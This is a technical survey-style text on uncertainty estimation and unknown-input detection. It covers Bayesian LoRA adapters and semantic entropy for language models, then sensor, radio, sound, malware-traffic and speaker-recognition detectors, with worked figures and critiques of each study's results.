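A cheaper approach is to treat only a few added weights as uncertain. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W_0$, it learns two thin matrices and adds their product:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. $B$ and $A$ together are called an *adapter*. A Bayesian adapter gives some or all of these numbers a probability distribution.

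*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Laplace-LoRA, argues that a posterior is most useful in fine-tuning. The benefit of Bayesian methods in pre-training is unclear because the data sets are so large, and pre-trained models already seem reasonably *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Fine-tuning tends to make calibration worse.

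*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms this with models from the Qwen3 family. The table shows accuracy and log loss before and after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log loss before | Log loss after |
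|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Common sense, two options (Winogrande) | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Logic circuits | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| Medical images (SLAKE) | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

On Winogrande, giving both options a probability of 0.5 would produce a log loss of 0.69. The fine-tuned model answers three quarters of the questions correctly but has a log loss of 2.61, so it must give many wrong answers a probability close to 1. On logic circuits, however, fine-tuning improved both accuracy and log loss.

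*Laplace-LoRA* applies the Laplace approximation to a finished adapter with weights $\hat\theta$, in four steps.

1. It measures the curvature of the fit to the training data and records it in a matrix $F$.
2. It places a Gaussian around $\hat\theta$ with covariance $\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $1/\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight.
3. For a new question, it calculates how strongly each logit depends on each adapter weight. If $J$ contains these slopes, the covariance of the logits is $J\Sigma J^\top$.
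4. It samples logits from the resulting Gaussian and averages their label probabilities.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$. A weight with $F = 99$ has a variance of 0.01, while a weight that never affected a training answer has $F = 0$ and keeps its prior variance of 1. If a question has two options and a logit of 2, and the logit has a slope of 2 with respect to only one of these weights, the logit variance is 0.04 for the first weight and 4 for the second. The approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues use then gives a confidence of 0.88 for the first and 0.78 for the second. The hospital's new ward was detected in the same way, but an LLM has no separate column for a new topic, so an unfamiliar question may depend mostly on weights that the training data determined well.

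*Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation*, which *BLoB* (2024) introduced, learns the distribution during fine-tuning. Each entry of $A$ has a mean and a standard deviation, and the weights for one sample are

$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ contains random numbers from a standard normal distribution and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If these were single numbers with $W_0 = 2$, $B = 0.5$, $A_\mu = 0.4$ and $A_\sigma = 0.2$, the combined weight would have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Training maximises

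$$\log p(D \mid W) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers despite the noise. The second keeps the learned distribution $q(A)$ close to the prior $p(A)$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. BLoB uses one sample per training step, and Samplawski and colleagues average ten samples for each prediction.

This distribution leaves out a lot of uncertainty. The noise passes through $B$, so with a rank of 8 it can change a layer's output in at most eight directions out of 4,096. The pre-trained weights $W_0$ are also fixed, so if the model learned something false in pre-training and the adapter has little effect on it, the samples can all repeat that error.

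Later methods mostly change where the noise goes or how to set its size.

- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), or TFB, adds noise to a finished adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps performance on familiar data within a chosen tolerance.
- ScalaBL (2025) learns a distribution over only as many numbers per layer as the rank, eight in the example above.
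- *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random. It uses a Gaussian-process prior and normalizing flows.
- Yang and Zhang (2025) leave the weight matrices alone and add Gaussian noise to offsets in the layers that rescale values inside the network.

### How well do Bayesian adapters work?

Samplawski and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL with MC dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters and *temperature scaling*. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which the user chooses to fit held-out data. With two options, for example, a temperature of 2 reduces a confidence of 0.98 to 0.88.

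On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, temperature scaling calibrated the ordinary adapter about as well as BLoB or TFB did, for models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty measures than an ordinary adapter with little training data, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. The advantage Raina and Schmah found on images also came from small training sets.

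The sampling methods need ten passes per answer, while temperature scaling needs one, so they were much slower. They used no more memory, because the passes ran one after another. Laplace-LoRA doesn't run the whole network for each sample, but it was still slower than an ordinary adapter and needed far more memory on large models. A typical training run took only 5 to 20 minutes.

However, a well-calibrated model can still be a poor detector. With two options, temperature scaling lowers every confidence but doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so it can greatly improve calibration without changing the AUROC. A Bayesian adapter can change the ranking, so it could be a better detector even when its calibration is no better. Comparing calibration can't show whether this happens.

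The evidence on unfamiliar topics is even weaker. In the standard test, researchers fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA and test it on other science questions or on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The topics may be new to the adapter, but the base model's training data probably covered most of them. Samplawski and colleagues consider this a poor test because the results mostly reflect what the base model learned before fine-tuning.

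They instead added noise to medical images and asked an 8-billion-weight model questions about them. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapter gave confident predictions even when it was wrong. Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL gave much less confident predictions when they were wrong, but temperature scaling was again competitive. The result shows that averaging over adapters can reduce overconfidence. Because the noisy images were also a covariate shift rather than a new topic, it doesn't show that averaging can distinguish a question about an unfamiliar disease from a hard question about a familiar one.

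The Bayesian methods showed the clearest advantage when the model chose its own training examples. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four formulas. Each round added the ten most uncertain examples and then restarted training. The Bayesian methods measured uncertainty by mutual information, and the ordinary adapter used entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the ordinary adapter, and ScalaBL did especially well. But averaging over samples can lower the log loss even if the chosen examples are no better, so it isn't clear how much choosing by mutual information helped.

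Most of these tests offer a fixed set of options, so differences in wording don't matter. For free-text answers, a program could draw a different adapter for each answer, but it would still have to decide which answers mean the same thing.

### Measuring the spread in meaning

*Semantic entropy*, which researchers at the University of Oxford described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning. A program asks the model the same question several times. A second model then judges whether each answer implies the other, and if two answers imply each other, they go in the same group. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the score is

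$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

If five answers say Canberra, three say Sydney and two say Melbourne, the entropy is about 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. If all ten say Sydney, however they word it, the entropy is 0, and the wrong answer looks completely certain.

Sebastian Farquhar, one of the method's developers, told Euronews Next that they wanted to find cases where a model is "wrong for no reason" rather than because of bad training data. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, from MIT EECS, makes a similar point about repeated questions in general. Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its self-confidence, and even the best models can be confidently wrong.

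This spread isn't epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense, because all ten answers come from the same weights. With only one weight setting $w$ in the entropy formula from the beginning, the mutual information between answer and weights is zero. If half of the weight samples from the posterior always answer Canberra and the other half always answer Sydney, the mutual information is 1 bit, but the semantic entropy calculated from any one of these weight samples is 0.

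Semantic entropy can also be high when a model makes no errors. "Name a prime number below 10" has four correct answers, and a model that gives each of them equally often has a semantic entropy of 2 bits. More training data wouldn't reduce this spread.

Semantic entropy is closer to total uncertainty than to purely aleatoric uncertainty because an LLM, like TabPFN, may learn to spread its probability when the data don't determine the answer, for example when its training text mentions a fact rarely or inconsistently. Semantic entropy therefore can't separate missing knowledge from a question with several good answers.

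A Bayesian version could draw several adapters and sample several answers from each. The semantic entropy of all the answers together, minus the average semantic entropy within each adapter's answers, would estimate the mutual information. But ten adapters with ten answers each would require 100 answers per question, and the method would still miss any error that all the adapters share.

### Estimating the missing answers

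With only a few sampled answers, some meanings may not appear. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. The basic *Good–Turing* estimate of the total probability of the unseen meanings is the number of meanings seen exactly once, divided by the number of answers.

If five of ten answers agree and the other five all differ, this estimate is 5/10, or 50%. Pan and colleagues use a variant that gives 29% in this case. Dividing the six observed meanings by the remaining 71% gives an estimate of about 8.5 meanings in total. Their method, SHADE, combines this estimate with a measure of how closely the answers are related, then calculates an adjusted entropy. With ten identical answers, the estimated missing probability is zero, so SHADE can't detect a consistent error either.

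SHADE was tested with four models, each with up to about 8 billion weights. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on four question-answering data sets.

| Score | 5 answers | 8 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.701 |
| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.639 | 0.616 | 0.649 |

With five answers, SHADE detected errors slightly better than simply counting the meanings, but with ten it did slightly worse. It was better at its more direct task, estimating how many meanings would appear in 100 answers. With five answers, its average error was 2.9 meanings, compared with 4.2 for the plain count, but this accuracy didn't make it a much better detector of errors. The comparison doesn't include token probabilities because SHADE is meant for models that hide them.

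### The University of Miami method

The October 2026 Finance.ua article *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»* ("Scientists have developed a method that can teach AI to say 'I don't know'") reported on a University of Miami method tested in 116 experiments. The experiments come from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026).

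The method calculates the probability of each whole answer by multiplying its token probabilities. It represents the ten answer probabilities as a smooth curve and treats this curve as a state of a simulated quantum system. It then calculates how much the curve would change if the system changed slightly. The method needs only an ordinary computer. It doesn't change the LLM's weights, so the result isn't a posterior over them.

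Answers whose probabilities seem unstable get a larger correction. If $p$ is an answer's original probability and $u$ its estimated instability, the corrected probability $\hat p$ maximises

$$-\log\big(\hat p^2 + (1-\hat p)^2\big) - \frac{\lambda}{u}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is largest at $\hat p = 0.5$, while the second keeps $\hat p$ close to $p$. A larger $u$ weakens the second term, so an unstable probability moves further towards 0.5. The method then groups the answers by meaning and calculates *Rényi entropy*, $-\log \sum_c p_c^2$, instead of the usual entropy.

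The paper illustrates this with ten answers to "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" Five were Saudi Arabia, and the others were Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq. Counting the answers gives an entropy of 2.16 bits. The paper weights them by their probabilities, which gives Saudi Arabia 89% and reduces the semantic entropy to 0.75 bits. But this calculation includes the probability of "Saudi Arabia" once for each time the answer appears, and it appears so often because it is probable. Including each distinct answer only once gives Saudi Arabia 61% and an entropy of 1.80 bits.

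The final score is 0.43 bits. Its low value seems to come from switching to the Rényi entropy formula, although Vipulanandan and colleagues present it as a benefit of accounting for uncertainty. Rényi entropy is only 0.34 bits before the correction, so the correction raises it. The text also states that Saudi Arabia becomes more probable after the correction, but in the table its probability falls from 89% to 86%.

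These problems concern one example, and the experiments are a better test. They used eight models from the Mistral, Falcon and Llama families, with 1 to 13 billion weights, on three sets of factual questions and one set of mathematical word problems. The 116 experiments combine these models and question sets with short or sentence-length answers and three levels of numerical precision. They are not independent, because they reuse the same questions and closely related models.

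### Does meaning beat token probability?

Vipulanandan and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary semantic entropy and three simpler alternatives. *Naive entropy* uses the probabilities of the answers without grouping them by meaning. In the oil example it is 2.81 bits, because the calculation treats the five identical answers as five different ones. *p(True)* asks the LLM whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True". The third is a small classifier trained on the LLM's internal features to predict whether an answer is right.

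The new method had a higher AUROC than these alternatives in most comparisons, and it usually matched or beat the best of them. Methods based on meaning consistently beat p(True) and the trained classifier. Naive entropy performed worse at lower numerical precision, especially on two of the factual data sets, while the new method's performance changed little. However, a win rate counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1, so it can't show whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

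According to Vipulanandan and colleagues, the trained classifier detects errors well on questions like those it was trained on but poorly on others. This makes it risky to use on unfamiliar topics. Their own method needs no labelled answers, but it needs token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. They acknowledge that results from models this small may not hold for much larger ones.

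## Does it work on sensor readings, radio signals, sound and network traffic?

A motion sensor in a watch produces readings all day. A program cuts this stream into short stretches called *windows* and classifies each one. Neighbouring windows usually overlap, so an event at the edge of one window lies nearer the middle of the next.

If each window lasts 2.56 seconds and overlaps the previous one by half, the detector makes a decision every 1.28 seconds, or about 2,800 an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar windows would then raise about 140 false alarms in an hour when every window is familiar. Detectors on machines can make decisions much more often. *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (Bosco, 2026), a seminar from the chip maker STMicroelectronics, describes a motor monitor whose windows last 0.64 seconds and overlap by 75%. It makes 22,500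 decisions an hour, so the same error rate would give 1,125 false alarms.

One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three flags in a row. If windows were independent, the chance of three false flags would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is about 0.35 alarms an hour. But neighbouring windows share half their readings, and even windows that share none usually come from the same person, sensor and activity. Suppose a false flag is followed by another 80% of the time. The chance of three in a row would then be 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, which is about 90 alarms an hour, in about 18 episodes. Raising an alarm after every flag would produce about 28 episodes an hour, so the rule would remove only about a third of the episodes.

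A rule that waits for three flags could miss a fall that lasts one second, because the fall fits completely inside at most two of these windows.

Averaging the scores of several windows runs into the same problem. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ scores has variance

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging over eight independent windows reduces the standard deviation to 35% of its original value. If the windows have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 81%, and no number of windows can bring it below 77%. Averaging therefore reduces brief noise but not the effect of a loose strap, which persists across windows.

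Overlap between windows can also make a test too easy. If researchers split windows randomly between training and test data, a test window can share half its readings with a training window. A fairer test uses people, machines or recording days that don't appear in the training data.

### A new class or a changed sensor?

Sensor readings drift over time even when the thing being measured stays the same. Suppose a detector flags any reading more than 1.96 standard deviations from its training average, which means it flags 5% of normal readings when the sensor is new. If the sensor's zero point drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation per day, the detector flags 17% of normal readings after ten days and 85% after thirty. Updating the average every week would prevent this, but it would also keep the detector from flagging the gradual change caused by a slowly wearing bearing.

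Differences between people and devices cause similar trouble. If a pair of smart glasses slips forward by 10°, gravity alone can change the accelerometer reading on one axis by 0.17 g, even though the wearer is sitting quietly. A Bayesian network doesn't by itself distinguish the slip from a new activity, because its posterior samples may disagree in both cases.

Bosco's motor monitor could mistake a harmless change of speed for a fault. It uses an autoencoder trained on the vibration spectrum of a healthy motor at seven speeds, from 1,800 to 3,960 revolutions per minute. The faults were an unbalanced disc and a magnet placed close to it. Bosco also ran the monitor at 2,300 revolutions per minute, between two of the trained speeds. This puts the rotation frequency at 38.3 Hz, compared with 36 Hz at the nearest trained speed. The spectrum has steps of about 1.6 Hz, so the rotation peak moves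 by one or two steps, and any vibration at ten times that frequency moves by about fifteen. The autoencoder could therefore reconstruct a healthy motor's spectrum badly. Giving it the motor's speed as an input might help, if training covered enough speeds.

### Posterior samples on a small chip

Many sensors run on small batteries and have little memory. Bosco considers deep ensembles and Bayesian networks generally unsuitable for such devices because both need extra forward passes and ensembles also need extra memory. He prefers detectors added to an ordinary trained network, but notes that they inherit its blind spots.

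This is a sensible default but too broad as a rule. If a new window arrives every 1.28 seconds, a device that runs its network 30 times has about 43 milliseconds for each pass. A very small network may be fast enough, although the extra passes still drain the battery. For the motor monitor, the limit would be about 5 milliseconds per pass. A device could also run one pass normally and take more samples only when the first result looks uncertain, but this would miss errors the network makes with high confidence. Alternatively, SNGP and last-layer Laplace approximations avoid repeated passes through the whole network.

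### Human activity

The motion-sensor result that McDougall and colleagues compared with their own came from WiSARD, a non-Bayesian *weightless* network that stores patterns from the training data in lookup tables. For each class, it measures how many of a new input's patterns are already stored. It rejects the input if the best match falls below the threshold for that class.

WiSARD's developers tested it on UCI-HAR, which contains recordings of 30 people wearing a smartphone at the waist. They used 46 summary statistics per window and left out one of six activities at a time. With the stricter of two ways to set the thresholds, WiSARD rejected an average of 45% of the windows from the missing activity. It rejected 99.9% when the missing activity was lying down but only 11% when it was walking. Excluding lying down, the average was 34%. With the more lenient thresholds, the average for all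 six was 12.5%. A detector can therefore have a good overall F1 score, as in McDougall and colleagues' comparison, and still miss most unknown activities.

Cortese, Solbiati and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test with smart glasses in *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor*. They left one activity out of training and tested each network on a person who wasn't in its training data. The test windows for known and unknown activities both came from new people, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging unfamiliar people.

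They used their own data set, which covers nine activities, and the public UCA-EHAR set, which covers six. Windows lasted three seconds and overlapped by half. The classifier, a small convolutional network, was 91.7% accurate on known activities in their own data and 87.4% accurate on those in the public data.

All six detection scores use the network's logits, and none uses a posterior over weights. *Energy* combines all the logits into a smooth approximation of the largest one. The nearest-neighbour ratio divides the distance to the closest example of the predicted class by the distance to the closest example of any other class. Two density scores model the logits of each class, one with a Gaussian and the other with *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump around every training example. *OpenMax* measures how far an input lies from its class average and moves some of the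 activation to an extra "unknown" class.

The table gives AUROC scores, with every activity counting equally in the averages.

| Score | Own data, average | Own data, breathing unknown | Public data, average | Public data, running unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.773 | 0.518 |
| Energy | 0.789 | 0.550 | 0.700 | 0.365 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.724 |
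| Gaussian per class | 0.858 | 0.678 | 0.815 | 0.668 |
| Kernel density | 0.869 | 0.675 | 0.811 | 0.637 |
| OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.683 |

Cortese and colleagues conclude that density scores work best, but the averages support this only weakly. The largest logit is within 0.01 of both density scores on their own data, and OpenMax is slightly ahead on the public data. The choice of unknown activity matters more than the choice of score. With kernel density, for example, AUROC on the public data ranges from 0.637 when running is the unknown activity to 0.962 when lying down is.

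"Breathing" means sitting still, and Cortese and colleagues suggest that training must include at least one such activity as a reference for low motion. On the public data, removing "still" hurt performance less, perhaps because lying down remained in the training data. Running was hard to detect because the network confused it with walking and climbing stairs. It also produces large accelerations. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem shows that large inputs can make a ReLU network very confident, which might explain why the energy score did worse than chance.

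Cortese and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two data sets, so they didn't test whether a network trained with the sensors in one pair of glasses works with those in another. On their own data, the results for walking, cycling, stairs and speaking depend on only five people. The network already uses dropout in training, so adding Monte Carlo dropout to the comparison would be fairly easy.

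Ensembles are the closest thing to a Bayesian method in these wearable studies. Cortese and colleagues describe *Deep Time Ensembles*, by Roy and colleagues, which combines networks trained on windows of different lengths and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Later work used this measure to detect falls as unknown events. The approach could suit movement data well, because a short window can show a sudden impact while a longer one shows that the person was walking beforehand. But the different window lengths can also make the networks disagree when someone switches between familiar activities.

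*Hi-OSCAR* (2025) arranges known activities in a hierarchy and assigns an unknown activity to the nearest group, to estimate what kind of activity it is. Its developers also released a data set of nineteen activities, including everyday tasks, commuting and rapid movements. A Bayesian classifier could use a hierarchy too. If it gives walking a probability of 0.45, climbing stairs 0.45 and sitting 0.10, it is unsure of the activity but 90% sure that the person is on their feet and moving. A fitness tracker could record that as "moving", but a fall detector needs to know more.

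### Radio signals

A radio signal's *modulation* is the way its transmitter encodes information by changing a wave's strength, frequency or phase. Receivers sometimes have to identify the modulation of a signal from an unknown source. According to *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition* (2023), new technology creates new modulation types, which a classifier with a fixed list would label as known ones. The paper's method reconstructs its input, as an autoencoder does, guided by information about the known classes.

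For radio signals, the difference between a new class and a changed sensor depends on the task. Two transmitters can use the same modulation but leave slightly different traces in the signal because their components aren't identical. A modulation classifier should ignore those traces, while a system that identifies individual transmitters relies on them. A detector tuned for one task could therefore fail on the other, even with the same recordings.

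*Open-Set Signal Recognition Based on Transformer and Wasserstein Distance* uses a transformer to extract features from the signal and adapts a method from image recognition. That method gives each known class a *reciprocal point*, which represents everything outside the class. Training pushes the class's examples away from this point, which leaves the space around it for unknown inputs.

To do this, the network needs a distance between one point and a set of examples. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that the examples would have to move to reach the point. Suppose a class has two examples, at 0 and 10 on a line, and its reciprocal point is at 5. The distance from the point to the class average is 0, even though neither example is near the point. The Wasserstein distance is 5, because each example would have to move 5 to reach the point.

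McDougall and colleagues report that this method outperformed OpenMax and other methods on electromagnetic signals, particularly those from mobile phones. The results from both radio methods support using reconstruction and distance for radio signals. Neither method puts a posterior over the network's weights, so the results don't show whether a Bayesian neural network would do as well.

Noise can also make modulation types hard to tell apart. Some differ only in how many phases they use, and noise can make four phases look like a continuous ring. Such a signal should ideally have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. But if the model was trained only on clean recordings, the noise is unfamiliar, so both could be high.

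### Ships, alarms and reactor faults

McDougall and colleagues also describe two industrial methods that compare new signals with a typical example, or prototype, of each class. Yang, Zheng and Li (2022) classify ships by their underwater sound. Their network combines a recurrent part, which reads the signal in order, with an autoencoder. It learns a prototype for each known type of ship and rejects a sound that is too far from all of them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) diagnose faults in nuclear power plants. Their network learns features that group examples of the same fault and separate different faults, then uses the distance to each fault's prototype. It was more accurate on known faults than on unknown ones, where its accuracy reached about 0.9 in the best experiments.

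These methods don't average over weights. The plain distance to the nearest template is equivalent to a Mahalanobis score in which every class varies by the same amount in every direction. This simplification can cause errors when some classes vary more than others. An engine that runs at many speeds may produce sounds far from its template, while a constant hum stays close to its own. A single threshold would then reject too many of the engine's sounds or accept too many other sounds that only resemble the hum.

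Another limitation of the nuclear plant result is that McDougall and colleagues describe the data as generated. Engineers can use generated data to test faults that would be dangerous to produce in a reactor, but the 0.9 result may not carry over to a real plant, where sensors age and operators repair equipment.

Bosco trained a detector on four household alert sounds: a crying baby, a knock at the door, an alarm clock and breaking glass. The unknown inputs were the other 46 classes in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. He also ran a test with images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on known and unknown inputs. The detector raised it by about 15 percentage points in one of these tests and 10 in the other, compared with using the highest softmax probability.

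YAMNet, the network that supplied the classifier's features, may have already learned the sounds that were new to the classifier, because it was trained on more than two million clips covering 521 classes. A smoke alarm could therefore have distinctive features even though it isn't one of Bosco's four classes. This is similar to using BERT for banking requests, and it makes the test a poor guide to sensors that have no large, general dataset.

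### Malware traffic

The report by McDougall and colleagues on earlier work includes one method closer to Bayesian inference. Li, Fei and colleagues (2023) developed DEMTR, which classifies network traffic from malware and tries to detect unseen attacks. It uses evidential deep learning, the approach behind Posterior Networks. In the usual version, the network gives each of $K$ classes an amount of evidence $e_k$, adds 1 to get the Dirichlet counts, and calculates the uncertainty as

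$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}$$

With five malware families and 45 units of evidence for one of them, the total count is 50 and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence at all, the total is 5 and the uncertainty is 1. How the evidence is divided among the families doesn't affect the uncertainty, just as it doesn't affect the total count in a Posterior Network.

This formula does not guarantee that unfamiliar traffic will get little evidence, because an ordinary evidential network, unlike a Posterior Network, can learn to output large counts anywhere. According to McDougall and colleagues, DEMTR had high F1 scores on both known and unknown traffic, but the scores fell quickly as openness increased. This is a serious weakness in security, where the share of known attacks keeps shrinking as new ones appear.

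An attacker who can see whether their traffic gets through could also search for changes to it that fool the detector, much as Gupta and Adami did with digital organisms. Good results on past attacks therefore don't ensure that a detector will resist an attacker who knows about it.

### Speaker recognition

Speaker recognition has a more explicit Bayesian test. In *VoxBlink2*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected about 10 million recordings from more than 110,000 speakers. They first trained networks to judge whether two recordings came from the same person. The best network had an *equal error rate* of 0.17% on a standard test, which means that at some threshold it wrongly accepts 0.17% of pairs from different people and wrongly rejects 0.17% of pairs from the same person.

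Lin and colleagues then proposed a harder task, in which the system has to match a voice with one of many enrolled speakers or report that the speaker is unknown. This gives a stranger many chances to be accepted by mistake. If there are 1,000 enrolled speakers and a stranger has an independent 0.17% chance of matching each one, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰, or 82%. Real errors aren't independent, but a large system still needs a much stricter threshold, which makes it reject more of its enrolled speakers.

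Erlygin (2024), in *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition*, used VoxBlink to test two methods, GalUE and HolUE. A trained network turns each recording into a list of features $z$, scaled to have length 1. An ordinary system accepts the recording if $z$ points in nearly the same direction as the features of some enrolled speaker. GalUE keeps this network but applies Bayes' rule to the speakers' identities:

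$$p(c \mid z) \propto \frac{1-\beta}{K}\,p(z \mid c), \qquad p(\text{unknown} \mid z) \propto \beta\,p_0(z)$$

Here $K$ is the number of enrolled speakers and $\beta$ is the prior probability that the speaker is unknown, which Erlygin sets to 0.5. The density $p(z \mid c)$ is highest in the direction of speaker $c$ and falls off away from it, while $p_0$ is the same in every direction. The denominator has a separate term for "none of these", as in the Dirichlet process mixture of Linderman and colleagues.

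Suppose 1,000 speakers are enrolled and the prior probability of an unknown speaker is 0.5, so each enrolled speaker has a prior probability of 0.0005. If the density for Anna is 5,000 times $p_0$, her term is 2.5 and the term for an unknown speaker is 0.5. If all other terms are negligible, the probability of Anna is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If Anna's sister is also enrolled and her voice fits equally well, the probability of each sister is only 2.5/5.5, or 0.45. The ordinary system gives the same similarity score in both cases because that score depends only on the closest speaker.

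Erlygin proves that GalUE makes the same decisions as the ordinary system with a suitable threshold. GalUE rejects a recording when the unknown term is larger than the term for any single speaker. In the example, this happens when the highest density is less than 1,000 times $p_0$, which amounts to a fixed threshold on similarity. The Bayesian calculation only adds a measure of how likely each decision is to be wrong.

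The uniform density for strangers is also a strong assumption. People who share a language or accent may have similar features, so strangers from the same town as the enrolled speakers could have features close to theirs more often than $p_0$ implies.

### Telling poor recordings from unknown speakers

GalUE trusts the features, which is a problem when a recording is poor. If Anna calls from a noisy train, her features may end up far from those of every enrolled speaker, and GalUE will be confident that she is a stranger. HolUE adds a second network that estimates how precisely a recording determines its features. It then averages the identity probabilities over the possible features:

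$$p(c \mid x) = \int p(c \mid z)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz$$

This resembles the predictive distribution of a Bayesian neural network, but it averages over features of one recording instead of over the network's weights. Erlygin leaves uncertainty about the weights to future work.

HolUE also replaces the single unknown speaker with a continuous range of possible strangers. A clear recording of a stranger matches only a small part of this range, while a noisy one leaves many possibilities. The certainty score is the KL divergence between $p(c \mid x)$ and the prior, which measures how much the recording narrows down the speaker's identity. Anna's noisy call would get a low score, so the system could ask her to repeat it instead of rejecting her.

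Erlygin tested the scores by removing up to half of the recordings, starting with the least certain, and tracking the F1 score on the rest. The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) is 0 if this works no better than removing recordings at random, and 1 if it removes all the errors first. The columns give the share of unknown speakers that the system accepted before any recordings were removed.

| Score | 1% accepted | 5% accepted | 10% accepted |
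|---|---|---|---|
| Recording quality only | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the similarity threshold | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GalUE | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HolUE | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Recording quality helped most when the system accepted few strangers, because it then rejected more enrolled speakers by mistake. Erlygin finds that these mistakes happen mainly with poor recordings. Quality helped less when the system accepted more strangers, because a stranger's recording can be clear. HolUE, which combines both signals, has the best result in two of the three columns, though the simpler GalUE is slightly ahead in the middle one.

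The abstract's claim that HolUE is better "in all cases" is too strong. On one set of face images, with 10% of strangers accepted, its PRR was 0.58, compared with 0.69 for distance from the threshold and 0.70 for GalUE.

HolUE's gain also depends on a step that isn't Bayesian. It splits the KL divergence into a part for enrolled speakers and a part for strangers, then combines them with a small network. Erlygin trains this network on validation data in which each decision is labelled right or wrong, and the errors include strangers accepted by mistake. In an experiment on faces, the trained combination reached a PRR of 0.79 to 0.87, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for GalUE alone and 0.26 to 0.52 for simply adding the two parts.

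*Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) later adapted HolUE to authorship and customer requests. It reports consistently better PRR than scores based only on text quality or on distance from the threshold, and calls the method "domain-agnostic". The basic calculation is easy to apply to text, since it needs only features and a list of known classes, but "poor quality" is harder to define. A muffled recording has lost information about the speaker, while a short message may contain everything needed to identify the request and almost nothing about who wrote it.

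### Which signals have had a Bayesian test?

The table groups the studies by how closely their methods resemble Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods may still have been tested elsewhere on a domain in the "other methods" group. The scores aren't comparable between rows because the studies measured different things.

| Type of method | Domain | Method | Treated as unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
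| Bayesian, over identities and features | Speakers | GalUE and HolUE | Speakers who aren't enrolled | PRR of 0.64–0.92 for flagging errors |
| Related to Bayesian methods | Malware traffic | DEMTR, evidential | Unseen attacks | High F1, falling quickly with openness |
| Related to Bayesian methods | Wearable sensors | Deep Time Ensembles | Falls, in later work | Cortese and colleagues give no scores |
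| Other methods | Smartphone motion | WiSARD | One of six activities | 12.5% or 45% of unknown windows rejected |
| Other methods | Smart-glasses motion | Six scores based on logits | One activity at a time, in new people | AUROC of 0.37–0.97 |
| Other methods | Radio signals | Transformer with Wasserstein distance | New signal types | Better than OpenMax |
| Other methods | Household sounds | Detector on YAMNet features | 46 classes of sound | 10 or 15 points better than softmax |
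| Other methods | Ship sounds | Distance from templates | New types of ship | Described as promising by McDougall and colleagues |
| Other methods | Nuclear-plant faults | Distance from prototypes | New faults | About 0.9 in the best experiments |
| Other methods | Motor vibration | Autoencoder | Imbalance, misalignment and new speeds | Demonstration without scores |
| Bayesian, only proposed | Medicine and cyber security | McDougall and colleagues' network | – | No test outside images |

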